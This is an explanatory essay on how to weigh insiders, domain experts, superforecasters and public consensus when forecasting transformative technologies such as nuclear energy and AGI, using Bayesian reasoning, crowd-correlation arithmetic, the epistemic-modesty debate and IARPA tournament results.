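# Insiders, experts and public consensus in forecasting transformative technology

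## The question and the people who disagree

A transformative technology changes how most people live and work, or how much power states hold over one another. Electricity and nuclear weapons qualify, and many researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to qualify too. Before such a technology arrives, people disagree about whether and when it will come. Some have information that others lack, usually because they work where the technology is being built. Others know the underlying science unusually well. Most people have neither advantage and have to decide whom to trust, a problem that *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) examines.

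### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke in Leicester to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His Cambridge laboratory was turning one element into another by firing particles at atoms, and some of these reactions released energy. Rutherford told the audience that nobody could control that energy well enough to give it commercial value, and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." The journal *Nature* reported that he called hopes of using this energy "the merest moonshine".

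Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring as the Nazis took power, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *England 1933*, recollections from many years later, he said that he thought about the remark as he walked through the city, and saw how it could be wrong while crossing a street at a traffic light. If an element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles discovered the year before) whenever it absorbed one, those two would split two more atoms and release four, the four would release eight, and after eighty such steps a single neutron would have become about a million billion billion. Once started in a large enough lump of the right element, this chain reaction would continue without the fresh supply of energy that Rutherford's experiments needed for every reaction.

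Szilard had never worked in nuclear physics and did not know which element would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He talked to the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, but neither was enthusiastic. He wanted to test all 92 elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to do it, but Weizmann could not raise the money. Szilard applied for a patent anyway, on 12 March 1934 according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and did not want the idea in print, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, the government department that ran the navy. The patent stayed secret until 1949.

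Imagine a listener in 1934 who knew what both men thought. The rule "trust the experts" pointed to Rutherford. The rule "trust the person who knows something you don't" pointed to Szilard, and the two rules gave opposite advice. (Even this is a little too neat. Rutherford had private knowledge of his own: a letter from that year describes measurements that his laboratory had not yet published. What Szilard had was an idea.)

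Szilard turned out to be right. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium splits when neutrons strike it, a chain reaction ran in Chicago in 1942, and the first bombs followed in 1945. But his case is weak evidence that listeners should side with the lone insider. Much of the patent describes reactions that do not work, including a chain in which carbon and beryllium exchange neutrons of two different weights. It identified no element that could sustain a chain reaction, so a physicist who read it in 1934 would have had good reasons to put it aside.

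These examples also suffer from a selection effect, a distortion caused by how cases got into the sample. People remember Szilard because the chain reaction worked. Nobody keeps a list of the inventors whose secret schemes came to nothing, and without that list one success cannot show how often such people are right. Similarly, Rutherford's worst forecast is famous, while his sound dismissals of bad ideas are not. Even that forecast may have been less wrong than people remember. In another account of the speech, he said only that atomic energy could not be put to use with the means and knowledge then available, which was true in 1933.

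### Four groups, and three things called consensus

An insider has relevant information that the public lacks, usually from working at the organisation that builds the technology. A domain expert knows the subject deeply, with or without private information. A superforecaster is a generalist whom researchers have identified by a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, typically about politics and economics. The general public is everyone else. The groups overlap. A senior scientist at an AI company is both an insider and a domain expert, though the company's accountant may be only an insider.

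The term "expert" is ambiguous because skill in a field differs from the ability to forecast it. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) uses Weinstein's earlier distinction between people who can strongly justify claims in a domain and people who can perform a skill well. Someone may be superb at training AI systems and still have no well-grounded view of when those systems will replace office workers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point about published AI researchers, who can build a career on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field.

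The same review lists the year by which each group saw a one-in-four chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. That year was 2026 for the leaders of AI companies (in January 2025), about 2032 for published AI researchers (in a 2023 survey) and 2047 for a panel of superforecasters (in 2022). The estimates were made at different times and used different definitions of AGI, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. The company leaders still had the shortest estimates in early 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists some of them among the forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years.

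Commentators often contrast insiders with "the consensus", which can mean public opinion as measured by polls, the prevailing view among experts outside the companies, or a market price, since what investors pay for a company's shares implies some view of its future. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors lose money when they are wrong. An insider's forecast can look eccentric compared with an opinion poll but ordinary compared with the view implied by a share price, so a claim that insiders "defy the consensus" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one.

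The three are also not independent of each other. Two days after Rutherford's speech, newspapers in New Zealand carried it as a short cable from London. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) had the line "Ideas prove moonshine", and the Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) had "Scientists' hopes blasted". A reader who then doubted atomic power agreed with the leading expert and with both newspapers, but all of that agreement came from Rutherford's opinion.

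### More information or better judgment

A listener can have reason to prefer someone else's opinion to her own because that person has more information, or because that person is better at working out what a given body of evidence supports. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), calls the first kind of person a database-expert and the second an analyst-expert. Hall was writing about the nature of objective chance, but the distinction applies just as well to people.

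An engineer at an AI company may see the test results of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence, released or not) months before the public does. That makes her a database-expert, even if she is not especially good at judging what the results mean for the economy. A superforecaster who reads only published papers, but weighs them better than most people would, is an analyst-expert. A research director who sees the unreleased results and has a long record of accurate forecasts is both.

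Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a weather forecaster to make the same distinction. A listener normally relies on both the forecaster's information and her judgment. If she is drunk, she still has the meteorological data, but the listener should no longer trust her interpretation of it. If the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds, the forecaster's judgment may be perfect, but her 5% chance of rain is too low because she doesn't know about the seeding. Similarly, a hospital manager may know far better than anyone at an AI company how long a hospital takes to adopt new software, which bears on when AI will change medicine.

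The distinction matters in practice because disclosure removes the database-expert's advantage but not the superforecaster's. Once the engineer's company publishes the test results, a listener needs her opinion no more than anyone else's. The superforecaster is still worth consulting after publication, because his advantage lies in interpreting evidence that everybody already has.

Unequal information does not explain all of the disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who share a background, an employer and a set of data still often disagree widely about how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. When two insiders with the same access give probabilities of 10% and 60%, a listener cannot use their access to decide which of them to believe.

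Szilard fits Hall's scheme awkwardly. He reached the idea of a chain reaction by reasoning, mostly from published physics, which makes him look like an analyst-expert. But anyone who heard the idea could have used it, so it was also like private information.

### Putting numbers on forecasts

Rutherford's "not likely ever" is hard to score because he did not say how unlikely. Modern forecasters usually state a probability, such as a 30% chance that an event happens by a certain date. A single outcome rarely refutes such a forecast, but people can test a collection of them.

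One test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Another test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

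Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and a forecaster who knows only this says "30%" every morning. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.7 on each wet day, which squares to 0.49, and 0.3 on each dry day, which squares to 0.09. The Brier score is the average of these squares, (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.21. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

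Suppose two other forecasters have a barometer that sorts the days into 50 unsettled ones, 25 of which turn out wet, and 50 settled ones, 5 of which turn out wet.

| Forecaster | Unsettled days | Settled days | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No barometer | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Barometer, sound judgment | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Barometer, overreacts | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

Better information, such as a barometer reading, improves the score of a forecaster who interprets it soberly. A forecaster who overreacts to the same reading does worse than one with no barometer, and no better than someone who says "50%" every day. For the same reason, a listener who simply copies the probabilities of a database-expert who is a poor analyst can end up worse off than one who never met her, even though her information is real.

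### Why technology is harder to forecast than rain

A weather forecaster makes a forecast every day and learns the result by the next evening. Election forecasters get fewer chances, but they have polls, past elections, a fixed date and an official count. A transformative technology arrives once, on no fixed date, with few close precedents. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, notes that calibration, in the sense of matching frequencies, is no use for events that occur only once. He still thinks it can be reasonable to treat experts as if they were calibrated, because they are often the best guide available. That is easier to accept for a meteorologist, whose past forecasts anyone can check, than for someone predicting AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI forecasting has a shortage of resolved forecasts, ones whose answers are now known, to measure forecasters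 against. Superforecasters do have measured records, but on short-range questions, and 80,000 Hours warns that their skill may not carry over to distant and radically new events.

The event being forecast is also hard to define. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a technology becoming technically capable, organisations deploying it, and it transforming society. These stages can be decades apart. Scientists achieved a nuclear chain reaction in 1942, power stations began to supply electricity grids in the 1950s, and nuclear energy today provides only about a tenth of the world's electricity. The wording of a question can also shift forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone told that "experts expect it by mid-century" therefore needs to know which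 outcome the experts were asked about.

Three more problems affect the credibility of anyone who says such a technology is close. Listeners usually have to act long before they can check the forecast. The forecaster may withhold the best evidence, as Szilard did when he handed the patent to the Admiralty, so outsiders cannot judge it. And the people with the most information often profit when others believe them, as the head of an AI company does when a bold forecast helps raise money.

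## How far a forecaster's word should move a listener

A listener who cannot check a forecast can still treat the fact that someone made it as evidence. Suppose a city official is deciding whether to retrain the city's clerks. An engineer at an AI company tells her that software will be able to do all of their work in five years. The average estimate from a large group of outside researchers is twenty years. The engineer and the researchers disagree about whether a certain way of training AI systems will keep producing gains. The official cannot follow the argument, so she has to decide how much the engineer's word should move her.

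### What the speaker would have said anyway

Say she starts with a 10% probability that the software will arrive "soon", meaning within five years. If the claim is true, the engineer would say "soon" with probability 0.9. If it is false, he would still say it with probability 0.6, because he and most of his colleagues have always been optimists. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 100, and he would say "soon" in 90 of those. It would be false in 900, and he would say "soon" in 540 of those. So the claim is true in 90 of the 630 cases where she hears it, or about 14%.

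A more reserved engineer would say "soon" with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If "soon" is true in 100 of 1,000 situations, a listener would hear it in 80 + 90 = 170 of them, and it would be true in 80 of those 170, or about 47%.

Bayes' rule, which both calculations use, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a speaker would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. The enthusiast's ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the reserved engineer's is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

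The enthusiast is more likely than his reserved colleague to announce a real breakthrough, but his word is weaker evidence because he would probably announce an imaginary one as well. He may be sincere and may understand the technology better than his colleague does, but this helps the official only if it makes him talk differently when the claim is false. She can get some idea of whether it does, even without technical knowledge, by finding out whether he was already saying "five years" ten years ago, or whether anyone at his company ever says "not soon" without losing standing.

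The enthusiast's doubts, though, would change her estimate a lot. If he said "not soon", the ratio would be 0.1 / 0.4, and her probability would fall from 10% to under 3%, almost as far as if the reserved engineer had said it.

Goldman uses the same ratio to work out how much a second believer adds to the first. When two people agree, he multiplies the first person's ratio by a second factor, which is the probability that the second person agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability of agreement if it is false. If two reserved engineers reach their views separately, their combined ratio is 64 and the official's probability rises to 88%. If the second is a disciple who repeats whatever the first says, the factor is 1 and the official stays at 47%, however many disciples there are.

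A disciple who sides with the first engineer only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. To add evidence, a second person needs some chance of noticing an error that the first one missed. Goldman's examples are someone who ran a separate experiment, and someone who listened to the first person's reasons, thought of new objections, and found that the objections failed.

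Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that dependent opinions can add evidence. For example, the listener may not know how good the first engineer is, and the disciple may have picked him carefully from among many. The disciple has no view of his own about the technology, but his choice is evidence about the engineer. Goldman's formula still holds, since the second factor is then larger than 1. But a listener should be slower to dismiss followers who had a real choice of whom to follow.

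### When one person outweighs a crowd

Most forecasters give a number or a date, so the official also needs a way to weigh these forecasts against each other. Let V be the variance of each outsider's error, which is the average squared error after removing any consistent tendency to guess early or late. Let r be the correlation between two outsiders' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

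The variance of the sum of n errors contains n terms of size V, one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of size rV, one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the mean = V(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the crowd grows, its error variance falls towards rV. With r = 0.5, that limit is V/2, the same as for the average of two people whose errors are unrelated. The table shows how many independent people a crowd is equivalent to.

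| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | A vast crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. Researchers who read the same papers and look at the same trend lines tend to be wrong together, so a survey of 2,000 of them may not tell the official much more than a survey of 20.

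We can now add the engineer's estimate to the crowd's. We assume that a typical outsider is off by about ten years, and choose units in which that is a variance of 1. With r = 0.5, the crowd's average has a variance of 0.5. The engineer is typically off by five years, so his variance is 0.25. We also assume for now that his errors are unrelated to the crowd's. If his estimate gets weight w and the crowd's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is w²Vi + (1 − w)²Vc, where Vi is the insider's variance and Vc is the crowd's. This is smallest when w = Vc / (Vc + Vi) = 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. The official's best estimate is then two thirds of the way from twenty years to five, which is ten years. The engineer gets twice as much weight as the whole crowd, although he is only twice as accurate as a single member of it.

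Bias changes this, and how much depends on whether she knows its size. If forecasts from this company have always come three years too early, she can add three years to the engineer's number and leave his weight alone. More often she will suspect that he is too optimistic without knowing by how much. She can correct for her best guess, but her remaining uncertainty counts as part of his error. If that uncertainty is about seven years in either direction, it adds 0.5 to his variance, which becomes 0.75. His share falls to 0.5 / 1.25 = 40%, and her estimate goes back up to fourteen years. Asking more engineers at the same company won't help much if they all share the bias. (Why insiders might have one is a matter for a later section.)

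The assumption that the engineer's errors are unrelated to the crowd's is also unrealistic, because he reads the same journals. Let C be the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how much error they have in common. The variance of the combined estimate gains a term, 2w(1 − w)C, and the best weight for the insider becomes:

w = (Vc − C) / (Vc + Vi − 2C)

Models of this kind go back several decades. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops one for normally distributed errors, and *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) covers experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information.

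Go back to the engineer without the bias, with a variance of 0.25. If C is 0.125, his weight rises from two thirds to three quarters. If C equals his own variance, 0.25, his weight is 100% and the crowd gets nothing. This happens when he has already absorbed everything the crowd knows. The crowd's error then consists of his error plus some extra error from things that he knows and they don't, so their opinion has nothing to add to his. For the same reason, nobody who has this morning's weather forecast needs yesterday's. (If C is larger still, the crowd's weight becomes negative and the best estimate lies beyond the insider's, on the side away from the crowd. In practice nobody knows C well enough to act on that.)

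An insider has absorbed all that the crowd knows only if he has the public evidence and gives it the right weight. That is plausible when the question is how well his company's next model will do on a programming test. It is much less plausible when the question is about the city's clerks, because the answer depends on purchasing rules, union contracts and how quickly offices change their habits, which the engineer may never have thought about.

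He also has to be free of unknown bias. Suppose the engineer knows everything the crowd knows but has the uncertain bias from before, so Vi is 0.75 and C is still 0.25. The formula gives him a weight of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, which is lower than the 40% he had when his errors were unrelated to the crowd's. The weight is lower because he and the crowd now share all the error that comes from things neither of them knows, so that error cannot explain why they disagree. The gap between five years and twenty must come from the crowd's ignorance (0.25) or his bias (0.5), and his bias probably accounts for more of it.

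### When to defer completely

The official needed a source for these variances. Elga separates the question of how good an adviser is from that of what a listener should do after judging the adviser's quality, and he answers only the second. He thinks the first question is as large as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis, and that its answer differs from field to field.

He starts with complete deference. To treat an adviser as an "expert", in his sense, is to satisfy this condition for every claim H and every set of probabilities P′ that the adviser might have:

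P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

P stands for the listener's own probabilities. On learning that the adviser's probability for H is 60%, the listener's becomes 60% too. That is a mistake if the listener knows something relevant that the adviser does not, as the cloud-seeder did. In that case she should treat him as a "guru":

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is the listener's extra information, and she adopts the probability the adviser would have if he learned it. Suppose the official knows that a contract protects the clerks' jobs for eight years. Instead of adopting the engineer's forecast unchanged, she should ask him what he would forecast if he knew about the contract. She can do this even if she cannot follow his reasoning, because he works out how the contract changes the forecast.

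Both conditions require the listener to trust the forecaster's judgment whatever he says, and Elga thinks this is almost never reasonable. If a trusted weather forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners would conclude she had gone mad. Listeners also cannot be certain that they are good at recognising good advisers. So a real listener should nearly always defer only in part.

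Elga's rule for partial deference is that a person who disagrees with an adviser should go back to the chance she gave herself, before the dispute, of being right if they came to disagree in circumstances like these. If that chance was 50%, she should now think that each of them is equally likely to be right, even if her own reasoning still seems convincing. Elga calls this the equal weight view.

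His argument for it uses two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them gave her own verdict a 70% chance of being right in every disagreement, she would gradually become very confident that she was the better judge, even though she had learned only that they disagreed. The rule does take the circumstances of a disagreement into account. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can trust her own sum, because she would have said beforehand that an answer this absurd was probably the wrong one.

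The city official can apply the rule to the two sides by asking which she would have trusted more before she heard their forecasts. She should be careful about asking them to rate each other. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions concerning souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about all the related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth her equal on abortion. An engineer and an academic who disagree about timelines probably also disagree about what existing systems can do and which tests matter, and each may rate the other poorly for that reason. Their ratings would then mostly reflect the dispute, so the official shouldn't count them as further evidence.

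### Judging experts without following their argument

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts conflict. A listener can assess the issue herself, which is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage, or she can assess the people. Goldman chose to assess the people. He lists five sources of evidence:

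- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who are in a position to judge experts think of them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The official cannot tell whether the engineer's premises are true or how well they support his conclusion, but Goldman points out that she can watch how the debate goes. If one side replies to every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, she has some reason to think the first side knows more, even though she cannot judge the replies. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of knowledge, because a coached witness gives those too. Secrecy makes this evidence weaker still in the engineer's case, since an objection he says he can't discuss will look unanswered even if he has the best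 answer to it.

Counting how many forecasters agree can mislead because their errors may be correlated. Goldman says that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another, and that he would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists were more numerous. He treats credentials as another form of agreement, since those who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that someone knows the field, but it is little evidence of whether the whole field is too cautious.

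A forecaster's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But a reader learns very little from knowing only that a company's study did not reach an unfavourable conclusion, since 95% of company studies did not. It is harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

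Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence, even though a novice seems to need expertise to tell whether an expert was right. He answers that novices can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't check earlier. Very few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must know something, particularly when there were so many possible answers that guessing would rarely have worked.

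The official can use this even though she can't evaluate the engineer's argument about training methods. If he said two years ago that software would be able to process a planning application by now, she can try it on one. But this tests his forecasts of what software can do over two years, and she wants to know what will happen to an entire occupation over twenty. Goldman also admits that a novice often can't find out experts' records. He suggests extending trust from experts with proven records to people they have trained or vouched for, but that helps only if someone in the chain has a record on the kind of question being asked.

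### Why two honest reasoners should not stay apart

The official might hope that the engineer and the academics would settle the matter among themselves, and a theorem implies that they should. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal.

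"Common knowledge" requires each person to know the other's probability, to know that the other knows hers, and so on without end. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities and still differ, because one does not know that the other knows his. The book also describes a more realistic route to agreement, which Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found in 1982. If two people keep telling each other their updated probabilities, they end up with the same one after a limited number of exchanges.

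Suppose, for example, that the engineer and an academic both started at 10%. The engineer has seen test results with a likelihood ratio of 9, which took him to 50%. The academic has seen different evidence with a ratio of 3, which took her to 25%. They tell each other only these percentages. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply to 27, and both people should move to 75%, which is higher than either of their own estimates. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Econlib quotes, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

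The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such people get close to agreement quickly by exchanging estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this result and lists as an open question when the estimate they agree on is close to correct.

Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that most criticism of Aumann's agreement theorem targets its assumption that people share a prior. He defends the assumption by suggesting that people who seem to have different priors may have started from the same one and had different experiences since. He also questions what would justify a person in preferring her own prior to someone else's, when for all she knows the two were switched at birth.

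Even if that is right as an ideal, the official does not know where the engineer started. Suppose he was at 45% before he saw any test results, because he has believed in this technology since he was a student. His 50% then reflects evidence with a ratio of only about 1.2, which would move her from 10% to 12%. If he started at 10%, the same 50% reflects a ratio of 9, which would move her to 50%. So she should ask what he believed before he saw the results, as well as what he believes now. She can use his answer without understanding the results, as long as he is honest and updated sensibly.

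If the engineer and the academics have argued for years and neither side has changed its view, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false in their case. They may have different priors, or someone may be reasoning badly or misreporting what they think, but the official can't tell which from the theorem.

### The dispute over epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that once a person knows what others think, her own view of the evidence should count for no more than the view of one other equally capable person. In practice, this means finding the group most likely to be expert on a question, believing what its members agree on, and not being confident in any answer if they disagree.

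Lewis begins with two equally capable people, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed a tree at length and know all of each other's reasons. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver, an outsider who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, and over 10,000 such trees he would do better by splitting the difference than by leaning towards either of them. Adam should say 60% as well, because he knows everything Oliver knows about how reliable the two of them are, and his opinion is not more accurate just because it is his own.

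The case is persuasive because both people have the same evidence. When they have separate evidence, averaging their estimates can be a mistake, as in the example where 50% and 25% combined to make 75%.

Lewis also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. If people's guesses scatter around the truth and their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has a typical error about a third as large as one person's, and the average of a hundred a tenth as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error never falls below 71% of one person's, however large the crowd. Lewis accepts that independence matters and gives the example of belief in God, which most people hold but did not arrive at separately.

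Much of the essay is about excuses for ignoring experts. Lewis asks people who say that economists are ideologically biased, "How are you better?" An amateur may have the same bias and less knowledge. Lewis is equally sceptical of people who think they have private evidence that overturns a consensus. The experts may already know about the evidence and consider it weak. If it is strong, it should persuade them once they see it, so the right probability to hold now is a cautious forecast of what they would then think.

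Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, takes the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that institutions full of clever people can keep making large mistakes when nobody inside them gains by correcting them, and that an outsider can sometimes tell when this is happening. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had created too little money for years. Lewis answers that Yudkowsky got this argument from a recognised authority. If so, the example shows an amateur choosing well between experts, which is easier than beating them all.

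Yudkowsky's more general complaint is that modesty ignores information. A person who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them should take that into account when estimating her own reliability. Defenders of modesty reply that any crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky thinks this objection would count against every rule for reasoning, since people can misapply any of them. He also asks why a modest person doesn't believe in God, as most people do. She could say that only the relevant experts count, but a believer could say that too and name priests as the experts. So she has to use her own judgment to decide who the experts are.

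Lewis concedes part of this. He writes that working out which experts are relevant, how independent they are and how they were selected starts to look like the detailed reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace. He also admits that his position is hard to apply to itself, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, and a modest person would presumably defer to them. He responds by exempting modesty from its own rule, a solution he calls inelegant.

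Yudkowsky does defer to people. His colleague Anna Salamon once advised him to improvise a lesson on sunk costs and see what happened, but he spent about two months writing one instead. An outsider going by reputation would have sided with him, but the lesson failed, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. In *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, he also warns that a sloppy thinker will find a broken institution every time he looks for one, and will end up dismissing what physicists say about the Higgs boson.

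So the two disagree mainly about how often an outsider can beat the experts. In a comment under his essay, Lewis reduces Yudkowsky's position to two claims, both of which he doubts: that experts do worse than a careful outsider would in a fair number of cases, and that the outsider can reliably tell which cases these are. He credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI, and little else, while another commenter considers the same circle's record very strong. Lewis says that a clear track record would be the best evidence, but both of them offer something closer to a handful of remembered cases, which has the same weakness as remembering Szilard and forgetting the inventors who failed.

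The two positions lead to similar conclusions for the city official, who cannot follow the technical argument. Using Yudkowsky's approach, she can notice that the engineer gains from optimism and that an academic loses little by predicting the technology ten years too late. Both observations lower her trust, but she can't tell which forecast is nearer the truth without judging the technical question herself. If she follows modesty, she gives no weight to her own impression of the debate and, because the experts disagree, avoids a plan that works only if one side is right.

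Lewis's rule about private evidence is more useful to her because she cannot tell how strong the engineer's unpublished results are, but she can at least estimate how far outside researchers would change their forecasts if they saw them. Suppose that before the company's last big release its staff were saying fifteen years and outside researchers were saying thirty, and that once the results came out the researchers moved to twenty-five, a third of the way to the staff's forecast. One release is not much to go on, but if the researchers would react the same way again, they would move from twenty years to fifteen, so she should plan around fifteen today.

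## What secret information and expertise have added in other fields

Intelligence agencies are a good place to study how much secret information improves forecasts, because governments spend heavily on it. The most famous comparison comes from a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. On 1 November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the tournament's top forecasters, amateurs without secret information, had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts, who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. The Washington Times (2014) repeated the figure the following April in an article that quoted one of the forecasters, a pharmacist.

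The study people usually cite for the claim found something different. If the claim were right, the city official in the previous section could ignore that the engineer has seen unpublished results.

### Amateurs against analysts

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the tournament, which ran from 2010 to 2015. Research teams competed to combine many people's forecasts of world events into one accurate forecast. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

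Over the same period, the intelligence community ran a prediction market on its classified network. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date costs 60 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is about 60%. The analysts traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts in this market.

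Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, compared the two groups with his colleagues Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten in an unpublished paper of 2015. They used 139 questions that both groups had answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, gives the average Brier scores as about 0.23 for the analysts' market and 0.15 for the Good Judgment Project's best method. That is an improvement of roughly 35%. (Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they can't be compared with those in the earlier example about rain.)

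This is probably not the source of the 30% claim, though it looks like it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column. He may have seen results from the year before, but they say they don't know.

In the "best method", volunteers entered probabilities and an algorithm, rather than a market, combined the most recent ones. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good past scores, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile, then moved the combined figure closer to 0 or 1 (a later section explains this step). The analysts' market did none of this, so the two scores differ partly because of who was forecasting and partly because of how their forecasts were combined.

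Only a few dozen of the thousands of volunteers whose forecasts went into the algorithm were also superforecasters. Even members of the project were confused about this and wrote in 2017 that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admit that their company's website added to the confusion.

The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market for some of its volunteers, which allows a fairer comparison with the analysts' market. The most obvious remaining difference is that only the analysts had access to secret information. Arb found that the two markets performed about equally. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress and written by the two people who run Arb, puts the amateurs' advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The average individual volunteer did notably worse than the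 analysts' market. This comparison puts the volunteers at a disadvantage, since a market pools many opinions, but it suggests that much of the 35% came from pooling.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler still defend a version of the popular claim. The following year, the superforecasters had their own market, which did about as well as the best algorithm on the same questions. That algorithm had beaten the analysts by 34.7% a year earlier, so perhaps a superforecaster market would have beaten them too. This guess is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and different questions. Also, failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good.

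Goldstein and his colleagues chose the best method after seeing the results, which usually makes the chosen method look better than it is. That had little effect on the 35% figure, because several other methods scored within 2% of the best one.

The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. Each question's score was averaged over the days it was open. An event that happened early closed the question, so each day's forecast counted for a larger share of the average than it would have if the event had never happened. A volunteer could therefore improve her expected score by exaggerating the chance that something would happen soon. The project rewarded its survey volunteers by this score, which the comparison also used, but both markets rewarded traders by a different rule, so the analysts had a slightly different goal.

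The corrected result is still surprising. People with newspapers and a search engine did about as well as analysts who also had classified reports, even though the analysts were database-experts in Hall's sense.

Secrets may help very little on such questions, or they may have helped while something else held the analysts back. Christian Ruhl, who has written about these markets, notes in a comment on Arb's review that intelligence analysts are specialists and that some may have used the market as a break from their work. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Markets also work badly with few traders, and a classified market can't let many people in. Another commenter says the volunteers received $150 gift cards for a year's work.

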